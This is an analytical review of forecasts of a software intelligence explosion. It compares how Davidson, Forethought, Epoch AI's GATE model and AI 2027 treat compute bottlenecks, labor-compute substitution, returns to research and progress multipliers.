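Skeptics of a software intelligence explosion often argue that machine learning research depends on experiments, that experiments need chips, and that past some point adding more AI researchers to write experiment code makes no difference. Tom Davidson sets out this objection and tries to answer it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note for Forethought, where he works.

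The economic version of the objection uses an estimate of how easily one input can substitute for another. Epoch AI borrowed its estimate from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson treats the output of the CES formula as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With α at 0.5, a laboratory that got an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers today but no new chips would improve its algorithms at most about six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2x to 100x.

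Some of Davidson's objections concern the evidence. Studies of ρ usually compare firms or years in which the amount of labor per machine differs by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise labor by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The studies also count additional workers, while AI would supply smarter and faster ones, which he expects to run into compute limits later than additional workers would.

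Davidson also notes that ρ tends to look higher over longer periods. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the workers will get in each other's way, but managers can redesign the work around them. Davidson takes this explanation from Jones and argues that AI researchers, who think fast, might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because finding a way to do research with fewer chips is itself a research problem, and the team would have to test its new methods on the chips it already has.

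Davidson's case depends mostly on how fast research could go. He talked with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as designing better experiments or making every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no comparable options. He concluded that a ceiling on the speedup below 10x was implausible and one below 30x hard to believe. With α at 0.5, a ceiling of about 30x implies a ρ of −0.2, so he settled on a range of −0.2 to 0.

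The result is sensitive to α, which he treats as less important. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6x, which he would reject, and keeping the ceiling at 30x would require a ρ of about −0.12. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. With equal weights on labor and compute, that is roughly right for a tenfold increase in labor, which gives 2.8x at −0.2 and 3.2x at 0. But a thousandfold increase gives 10x and 32x, a large difference for anyone predicting the pace of progress.

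Davidson's other main argument is that compute matters only because labs need it to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the number of possible experiments grows along with research labor during a software explosion. A skeptic could reply that only "near-frontier" experiments count, those that use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run. Davidson thinks researchers may be able to learn from much smaller runs. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

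Finally, he questions whether a laboratory's slowest input has to limit it. There may be several ways to improve AI, including better data and better software around a finished model, and the laboratory can choose whichever needs the least compute. Overall, he gave a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. In the Forethought note, he stresses that compute limits might take effect much sooner than he expects.

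### Does the formula fit the past?

In the LessWrong comments on Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the formula itself. He argued that the ceiling calculation assumes that today's laboratories have labor and compute in balance. He imagined a company with today's chips and a single slow-thinking employee. With a ρ of −0.4, the same calculation would imply that billions of superhuman researchers could make this company only a few times faster, which is absurd because real laboratories are already far faster than that.

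Davidson replied that Bob's company was obviously out of balance, because Bob would have no use for more chips. Real laboratories pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input is close to worthless. This is a fair defense of the calculation at one moment, but it does not explain how laboratories could have been in balance all along.

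Greenblatt uses recent history to attack that weakness. Three or four years earlier, laboratories had about 100 times less compute, and he thinks that more researchers would obviously have helped them even then. If labor and compute were in balance then and ρ is well below 0, the hundredfold growth in compute since should have made labor the scarce input. With a ρ of −0.4 and an α of 0.5 at the earlier date, the ceiling on what extra labor could add today would be more than 140x if labor had not grown since, and about 23x if it had grown tenfold. Even the lower figure is four times the ceiling that skeptics calculate. Greenblatt also noted that under strong complementarity a laboratory should spend a falling share of its budget on compute as chips get cheaper, which does not seem to have happened.

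This persuaded Davidson to move further towards a ρ above −0.2 for the simple model. He thought the objection was weaker if E counts near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a laboratory with enough compute for five of the largest runs can do 500 of them. Both its total compute and its largest run have grown enormously, so the number of experiments has stayed roughly level or fallen a little, while effective labor has grown perhaps tenfold. A ρ of −0.4 is compatible with that history. It would also explain why compute budgets have not shrunk, because laboratories need ever more chips to keep running the same number of experiments. When Whitfill and Wu estimated substitution from company data, their estimate changed from easy substitutes to near-perfect complements once they counted experiments this way.

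A thought experiment from Greenblatt applies to both versions. Suppose an AI company had OpenAI's resources, but its staff were aliens who thought ten times more slowly, and the best of them was about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that the company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's and as good as its best researchers should progress about ten times as fast, or more. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns to better researchers stopped just above the human level. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version would have to claim that extra chips would be useless to the aliens. Davidson doubts this, because even slow researchers could use more chips to search automatically over many designs.

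Greenblatt found one way the speed-up from extra labor could still have a low ceiling. The CES formula treats the inputs alike, so adding compute without labor should hit a limit too. In an asymmetric model, more compute always speeds up progress, while labor multiplies that speed by a factor that stops growing at, say, 10x, however much compute there is. This could be true if there is a best possible way to design an experiment and no number of tiny experiments can replace a big one. The model implies that if compute and labor grow together for long enough, additional researchers eventually contribute nothing. Greenblatt found this a bit wild, but Davidson did not, because the largest training runs grow too and researchers may learn nothing from runs a billionth of their size. Both considered a limit of this kind possible, but neither expected it to prevent a tenfold speed-up.

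Davidson also proposed a limit on how many experiments a laboratory can finish per day when each has to wait for the last. The history of compute cannot refute this limit. He sketched weekly progress as rising with the logarithm of research effort, so that it grows in step with effort at first and then flattens. Suppose progress equals ln(1 + R) and R is 10 today. Going ten times as fast would then take about 2.6 billion times as much effort. Davidson does not believe the limit is this severe. It would imply that other sciences stopped benefiting from more research long ago, and the modeler has to pick the constants so that the flattening starts right after today's level. He accepts a milder version, but this is the same effect of waiting that pushes λ below 1, so a forecaster who includes it in both λ and ρ would count it twice.

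### Getting more from the same chips

Most of these arguments depend on how much more a laboratory could learn from its existing compute if it had unlimited labor. Some ways of learning more are ordinary. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 standard training runs a month, and bugs ruin 20 of them. Careful checking by AI could save ten of those, leaving 90 useful runs instead of 80. If four runs in five are clearly failing a quarter of the way through, stopping them there cuts the compute needed for five runs from five units to two, which makes room for 2.5 times as many runs. If runs a quarter of the standard size are just as informative, using them multiplies the number of runs by another four. Together these changes would give 900 useful runs a month instead of 80 on the same chips.

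Research taste also increases how much researchers learn from a given amount of compute. A researcher who can predict which ideas will fail can skip those runs, and one who designs a run to answer two questions gets twice as much from it.

Several of these savings have limits. Removing every bug would raise the number of useful runs by only 25%. Stopping failing runs can at best reduce their compute use to zero, which in the example allows five times as many runs. Shrinking the experiments has no such limit. Whitfill and Wu represent it with a factor x, which multiplies the number of near-frontier experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. Better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they make the experiments and the largest run more efficient in the same proportion. With a fixed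 stock of chips, a laboratory can therefore increase that number only by learning to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

### When small-scale results do not carry over

The evidence is mixed on whether results carry over from small models to large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divided past advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, belongs in the second group. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. As models grew, it became very useful. A laboratory that relied only on small runs could have discarded it, and extra labor spent analysing those runs might not have revealed the mistake.

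Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago's XLab trained a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a tenth the size of the full model. Three techniques that help at any scale together gave the equivalent of 3.5x more compute. Drawing on the literature, the team estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, gives a 10–50x gain at large scale but little or none in small models. Josephson suggests that advances that help mainly at large scale might account for about 99% of the total gain so far. If so, AI researchers limited to small runs would find many modest improvements but miss most of the potential gain.

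The 99% figure is weak evidence. It largely reflects one invention, because nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also classified techniques partly from published papers instead of testing each at several sizes. It measured only how well models predict text, which leaves out the later stages of training, where laboratories often run many experiments on smaller models.

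Josephson's answer to Davidson is more persuasive. He thinks "small" experiments kept getting bigger, so progress did not slow when near-frontier runs became scarcer. A test on a few hundred modern chips is small next to a frontier training run, but it is huge by the standards of a few years earlier and probably large enough to show whether a scale-dependent idea works. If he is right, researchers can extrapolate across a moderate gap in size, but the experiments they extrapolate from have to keep growing. Labor could then replace compute up to a point, which corresponds to a ρ somewhat below 0.

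Historical data may also exaggerate how much algorithms depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues observe that laboratories had no reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs while their own runs were growing several-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find such methods, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. Past data cannot show how well this would work, because frontier companies have never had to try it.

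Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. Another would take methods found in small runs and test them at successively larger sizes. The second would be especially useful for estimating how far labor can replace compute, but it needs enough chips for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have those.

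## The models of Davidson and Epoch

A forecast requires values for λ, β and ρ and an assumption about how much extra labor AI will supply. Tom Davidson and Epoch AI have both made such forecasts, with very different assumptions about the labor. In Davidson's 2023 framework, AI takes over research tasks a few at a time. His 2025 model starts when AI can do all of them. In Epoch's model, AI does no research itself and speeds it up only by making the world richer.

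### Davidson's framework of 2023

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that noticeably affects the economy to AI that can do every task. He predicted ability from effective training compute. His framework also includes chip research and spending on chips, so compute keeps growing.

AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of research tasks. Davidson's "FLOP gap" is how much more effective compute AI needs to do everything than to start to matter. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a measure of computation. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, full automation arrives four years after AI starts to matter, or sooner if AI speeds up its own development.

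The labor multiplier is therefore a result of the framework, not an input. To see how it grows, combine research tasks with the CES formula from the previous section, but between one task and another instead of between labor and compute. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks so cheaply that they never hold anyone up, and people move to the tasks that remain. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, and the labor multiplier is

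m = (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With an illustrative ρ of −0.5, this equals 1/(1 − f)³. The multiplier is 2.9x when AI does 30% of the tasks, 8x at 50% and 1,000x at 90%. If people could not switch tasks, it would be only 4x at 50%. These are upper limits, because AI labor also needs chips to run.

A second substitution parameter determines how this labor combines with compute. If labor and compute have equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, 8x labor gives only about 2.5x research effort. This parameter determines how much a shortage of chips limits both people and AI systems. It is easy to confuse with the parameter between tasks, which determines how much the work that only people can do limits the AI systems.

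According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which borrows several of Davidson's values, he estimated the returns to hardware research, r, from data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. His estimate was about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. To judge how far algorithms could improve, he compared his median guess for the compute needed to train human-level AI, 10^36 operations, with the roughly 10^24 that a human brain performs in thirty years.

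### Starting from full automation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden model software progress in more detail, but only for the period after AI has automated all AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed during that period. "Software" includes data and improvements to finished models as well as training algorithms.

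They define full automation as AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives a labor multiplier of 900. This definition is a compromise. With a multiplier of 10, the simulated acceleration would take years, long enough for the growth in chips that they leave out to matter a lot. With a multiplier of 100,000, much of the acceleration would have happened before the simulation began.

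Labor and compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1), each with a weight of one half. After the initial speed-up, AI labor grows in proportion to software quality. Four parameters determine the outcome: the size of the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of software, and the degree of crowding among parallel workers.

### From 900 times the labor to an eightfold speed-up

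Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up of software progress at 8x, with a range of 2x to 32x. One of their methods uses the formula with λ at 0.6 and labor's weight at 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8x, as fast. The crowding exponent λ doesn't apply to thinking speed, so researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 30^0.5, or 5.5x, as fast. Multiplying the two gives 15x.

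Surveys give similar figures. Five researchers who considered the same 900-fold increase estimated on average that AI progress would speed up 5x in total, which corresponds to about 10x for software if software accounts for half of progress. Their separate estimates for each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, implied 28x. Another estimate, based on how much researchers expect to slow down with a tenth of their compute, gives 21x.

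Forethought's median is lower than all of these. Davidson and Houlden chose it because weaker AI will probably have found many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives. That is a sensible reason, but they have no measurement showing that the right figure is 8 rather than 5 or 12. The formula would give almost the same number (7.7x) if one treated the whole 900-fold increase as extra headcount.

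The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters much more at 900x than at the multipliers that companies report today. If the increase counts as headcount and λ stays at 0.6, a ρ of −0.2 between labor and compute would cut the initial speed-up from 7.7x to about 4x. A ρ of −0.65 would cut it to 1.9x, which is below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. They call the assumption important, but their simulation never varies it.

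### Returns to research and the limits of software

Their returns parameter, r_cog, counts only labor. It is λ × 0.5 / β, so it equals this report's r multiplied by labor's weight. Progress accelerates after the initial speed-up if r_cog is above 1. Their median of 1.2 comes from one measured value and a series of adjustments.

| Step | r_cog afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's data on training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
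| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements to models after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments no longer grow | 3 |
| No new methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The median is close to the measured value only because large adjustments cancel. The doubling in the second row is a judgment about how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a more capable model. Experiments with small models suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without this step, the remaining adjustments would leave r_cog at about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden also made a separate estimate of 1 to 2, which ignores gains in capability and counts only lower running costs, but they did not apply the last three adjustments to it.

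Their range for r_cog runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for each doubling within it. With that distribution, the two ends of the range determine the chance that progress accelerates, which is 58% and which they report as about 60%.

They estimate the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI with human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for thirty years uses about 10^24 operations. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 10^2 to 10^6.

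Human learning is probably also far from the limit. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but sees only about 10^9 data points in thirty years, whereas language models train best on around 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden guess that learning from more data could make training 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. They also include smaller factors for more relevant data, better teaching, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, and easier coordination between copies. The low guesses multiply to 10^4 and the high guesses to 10^14, but they cut the high figure to 10^10 because some factors may overlap.

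The distance to the software limit is a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, with a median of 11. As software approaches the limit, r_cog falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero.

The last number, p, is λ multiplied by labor's weight. It measures how much faster progress gets when parallel labor doubles, and it determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. The median is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the range is 0.15 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for λ.

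### One run of the simulation

The program repeats a few lines of arithmetic. Each pass doubles software, adds the time this took to the clock, and works out how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r_cog − 1))

It then lowers r_cog a little and starts again. Before full automation, software doubles every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. With the median speed-up of 8x, the first doubling after automation takes 3/8 of a month, or about eleven days.

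With p at 0.3 and r_cog at 1.2, the next doubling takes 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, times as long as the one before. The median distance to the limit is 11 years of progress. A year of progress is four doublings of effective compute, each equal to two doublings of software, so the limit is 88 software doublings away. Each software doubling lowers r_cog by 1.2/88, or 0.014. Repeating these steps gives the following run.

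| Months since full automation | Software doublings | r_cog | Speed of software progress against 2020–2024 | Years of overall AI progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8x | 0 |
| 2.7 | 8 | 1.09 | 10x | 1 |
| 5.0 | 16 | 0.98 | 10.7x | 2 |
| 7.3 | 24 | 0.87 | 9.5x | 3 |
| 10.3 | 32 | 0.76 | 6.6x | 4 |
| 15.0 | 40 | 0.65 | 3.4x | 5 |

The last column measures combined software and compute progress in years at the old rate, so each year in it takes two years' worth of software progress.

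Progress speeds up for about five months, then slows because r_cog has fallen below 1. The first year produces about 4.4 years of ordinary AI progress, compared with 4 from a constant eightfold speed-up without any feedback from better software. So at the median values, nearly all of the first year's gain comes from the initial speed-up. The feedback adds much more when r_cog starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

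### Results and criticism

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing parameter values at random from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years in 18%. The same amounts of progress happened within four months in 41% and 12% of the runs. They round the one-year results to 60% and 20%. For comparison, they note that about three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

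The 60% estimate follows almost directly from their assumed range for the initial speed-up. Compressing three years of overall progress into one requires an average software speed-up of 6x, and 60% of that range lies above 6x. The estimate for ten years also depends on r_cog and the distance to the limits, which they know less about.

Davidson and Houlden tested two variants. In one, the laboratory uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI help increases gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. They attribute this rise to the higher values of r_cog and the longer distance to the limits that they assumed for the gradual version because it starts earlier. Davidson has said that with unchanged parameters, the gradual version would show a slower acceleration.

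The model leaves out growth in chips after full automation, though such growth would speed up progress. It also leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review, and it does not model data separately. AI researchers would have to produce new training data themselves, and they would probably find nothing as convenient as the internet. Davidson agreed with a reader that not modeling data separately is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

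Some readers thought these warnings were not enough. One argued that a long paper with growth equations and thousands of random draws looks far more rigorous than its evidence allows. He asked why learning algorithms better than the brain's should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times instead of 300 or three million times. He added that much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

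Davidson conceded the point about learning algorithms. That item was roughly a catch-all for improvements he had not listed, and he had estimated it by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He also removed the word "exactly" from his description of the explosion's size. But he rejected the idea that the formal model made the forecast worse. The model is four lines of code, other people can put in their own values, and without it he would have understood less well what his guesses implied.

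This defense justifies the method, but it doesn't make the ranges any better. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from around 15% to around 25%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The three-year estimate is therefore much less sensitive than the ten-year estimate to a large error in this input, which is the most speculative one.

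### Research as spending in Epoch's GATE

GATE simulates the world economy. Investment pays for chips, chip research and software research, which increase effective compute. This lets AI automate more of the tasks people do for work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and each kind of investment.

Software efficiency, S, follows the equation for crowding and depletion, except that the research input is money:

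growth rate of S = θ × (research spending)^λ × S^(−β)

Epoch AI writes φ for the exponent that this report calls β. The constant θ is set to match today's growth rate, which the modelers put at 70% a year on spending of about $5 billion. The model does not separate researchers from experiment compute and has no equivalent of a labor multiplier.

The value of λ is based on an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers working on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well recorded. The modelers multiply this by 0.35 to get 0.14, because a 1% rise in spending raises research labor by only about 0.35%. The parameter table lists 0.0625 as the default for software, apparently because the default and the lower bound were swapped, but the calculation of θ uses 0.14. The modelers take a value of 1.25 for returns to research labor from earlier studies of software, so β is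 0.4/1.25, or 0.32.

With λ at 0.4, ten times as many researchers would make software progress 2.5x as fast, but ten times the budget would make it only 1.4x as fast. The 0.35 exponent that causes this difference also lowers the returns from 1.25 per doubling of labor to 0.44 per doubling of money. That exponent may be reasonable for a laboratory that has to hire scarce people, but it is a poor guide to AI labor, which a laboratory can copy. The modelers say that users can adjust the exponents to model a more automated research process.

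GATE also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times today's level. As software approaches the cap, the growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of efficiency. When efficiency reaches 100 times today's level, which is halfway to the cap on a logarithmic scale, the cap halves the growth rate and depletion divides it by a further 4.4. To keep software improving at the original pace, the planner would then have to spend about five million times as much as at the start, far more than the world produces.

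This is why Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, is not possible in GATE. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. This result is not evidence against such an explosion, because the modelers left out the direct route by which one could happen.

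Chip research follows the same equation but with higher returns, for which the modelers use Davidson's estimate of 5.2. Better chips raise the efficiency of newly bought hardware only, whereas better software applies to every chip already in use.

### What the value of −0.65 relates

GATE's best-known parameter is a ρ of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61, in the formula that combines all the labor tasks in the world economy into a single total. It measures how far abundant work of one kind, such as bookkeeping by AI, can make up for a shortage of another, such as nursing by people. GATE contains no estimate of how researchers and experiment compute combine in an AI laboratory.

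The evidence behind it also concerns the whole economy. Epoch AI starts from a survey of studies that put long-run elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87, which correspond to ρ values of −1.22 and −0.15, and chooses a value near the middle. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. The modelers rule out values above zero because they want unautomated tasks to act as bottlenecks.

In GATE, a substitution parameter of −0.65 still allows large gains from partial automation. Under the formula from Davidson's framework, if AI does half of all labor tasks and people move to the rest, the effective supply of labor rises up to 5.8x. The ceiling was only 2.9x when the same parameter was applied to labor and compute with equal weights. The ceilings differ because people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, but moving people does not add compute. A forecaster who applies GATE's −0.65 to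 a laboratory needs a separate argument that researchers and chips substitute for each other about as well as tasks do across the economy.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, doubted that a single fixed value of ρ was right even for the economy. He praised the model highly, above all for treating chips and software separately, and recommended publication, but he called the constant ρ a significant limitation. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals may later replace or manage them, so tasks that complement each other today may not in ten years. He thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy.

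### Epoch's doubts about its own results

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centers.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic by adding developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times actual investment. Potlogea and Ho do not know which missing piece explains the gap. They conclude that economists who are sure AI cannot cause explosive growth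 are overconfident, as are people who are sure it will.

In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. GATE also omits three things that matter more than its growth rates for converting a labor multiplier: experiments that compete with labor, a limit on how fast steps can follow one another, and a separate role for data.

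### More than one feedback loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Houlden and two other economists, models research automation together with the wider economy. Growth in this model can accelerate even if r for software is below 1, so Forethought's 40% chance of a slowdown after the initial speed-up may not apply if chips also improve. Hardware could matter a lot if Davidson's estimate of 5.2 is roughly right. These results concern growth over years, so they are little help in converting one company's current labor multiplier into a rate of algorithmic progress.

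### The parameters side by side

If the number of researchers rises tenfold, with each working at ordinary speed and the supply of chips unchanged, Forethought's median values make software progress 2x as fast. GATE's exponent for labor, before the modelers convert it into money, makes it 2.5x as fast. The results are close, but Davidson and Houlden use a higher λ and then reduce the gain because chips are scarce, while the Stockfish estimate behind GATE is an exponent on labor alone.

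| | Davidson's 2023 framework | Forethought (2025) | Epoch AI's GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor multiplier | Grows with the share of research tasks AI can do | 900x, from one day to the next | None |
| λ | Below 1 | 0.6, or 0.3 after labor's weight | 0.4 for labor, 0.14 for money |
| Substitution | One ρ between tasks, another between labor and compute | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) between labor and compute | ρ = −0.65 (σ = 0.61) between tasks in the whole economy |
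| r | 5.2 for hardware | 2.4, or 1.2 after labor's weight (0.4–3.6) | 1.25 for labor, 0.44 for money |
| Initial speed-up | None; AI help builds up gradually | 8x (2–32x) | None |
| Leaves out | A detailed account of software after full automation | Growth in chips, delays for safety checks, data | AI that does research, experiment compute, data |

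## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation on the day AI can do all AI research. *AI 2027* starts earlier, with AI that can do all the coding but still needs people to choose the experiments, so it has to estimate how much faster research goes when only coding labor becomes abundant. The April 2025 version listed the likely gains and multiplied them. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced the list with a set of equations, which estimate a much smaller research speedup from AI that cannot yet do all the coding.

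### Four milestones

The forecast Kokotajlo and Lifland published with the scenario has four milestones, each with a progress multiplier. With a superhuman coder, a company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all research tasks. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

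| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | – | – |

The last column is calculated with a multiplier that grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. For example, 95 years of work would take 0.38 years at a constant 250x, but it takes 0.16 years because the multiplier rises from 250x to 2,000x. Assuming that training compute stays fixed and that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

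The scenario's dates did not come directly from this calculation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team finished the takeoff forecast late, when changing the story would have taken a lot of work. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

### How a hundredfold speed-up in coding became 5x

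A superhuman coder is at least 30 times as fast as a person, and the company can run many copies of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a speed-up of about 100x in coding. Because coding is only one step in research, they looked for ways that fast, abundant coding could save time or chips in the other steps.

| Effect of nearly free coding | Guessed effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5–3x |
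| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2x |
| Catching bugs and stopping runs early | 1.2–2x |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1–1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8–1x |

The largest gain comes from putting all of a company's chips behind one project for a while. Companies spread their chips over many teams partly because one team could not keep them all busy while it was writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them would make it work only about 1.5x as fast today, but about 5x as fast if code took almost no time to write.

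Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. AI 2027 settles on 5x and calls it a guess. Extending the same list to the superhuman AI researcher gives 417x, which AI 2027 rejects as too high, acknowledging that this result also counts against the 5x.

### What the surveys contributed

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on two estimates from survey answers, 26x and 24x, and chose 25x.

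The 26x estimate begins with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast on the same chips, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow them to 0.6x their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4x, because safety research tends to need fewer chips than work at the largest AI companies, and extrapolated to 0.22x for a thirtieth. Multiplying by 30 gives about 7x. They then guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by another 3x. Forethought's formula gives 5.5x and 2.8x for these two steps, so the two groups roughly agree on the speedup from extra copies of today's staff.

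They differ over the gain from better researchers, which Forethought's initial speed-up leaves out. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median employee. The median answer was 6.25x, higher than the 4x they had expected. A real company already employs some of its best people, so they counted half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5x. They then divided this by roughly two, with a wide range, because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

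The 24x estimate is based on answers from the five researchers whom Davidson and Houlden also relied on. Their average answer corresponds to about 10x for algorithms alone, which Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by the same 2.5x for better researchers. Because both estimates depend on the same researchers' answers, their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

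Those answers matter even more for the higher multipliers. The eight estimated that better choice of experiments, without better engineering, would give a 3.25x gain. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x. An estimate of 2x would have given 100x. The jump to the next milestone is about 1.25 times as large, which would multiply progress by 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut this to 8 because they expected the returns to research to fall.

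Their human-only times depend on similar guesses. They suppose that the world will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time an AI matches a company's median researcher. If people then needed five more years to build an AI that matches the best researcher, cumulative research would grow by 0.6 doublings while research speed grew about 5x, or 2.3 doublings. The returns would be about 4 doublings of research speed per doubling of cumulative research. If people needed ten years, the returns would be 2.3.

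Davidson estimated r at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think he gives too little credit to new abilities, because he starts from how much less compute it takes to match an old model. Old methods may be unable to produce some abilities, however much compute they use. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think that past efficiency gains understate r, but it doesn't show by how much.

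In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment and is very uncertain. It describes this as unavoidable because there is too little evidence for a conclusive extrapolation, and it points readers to a new model.

### The new model, step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the present to superintelligence and allows chips and staff to grow. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised its equations after spending about an hour with two of its developers. The equations, with the developers' central values, are as follows.

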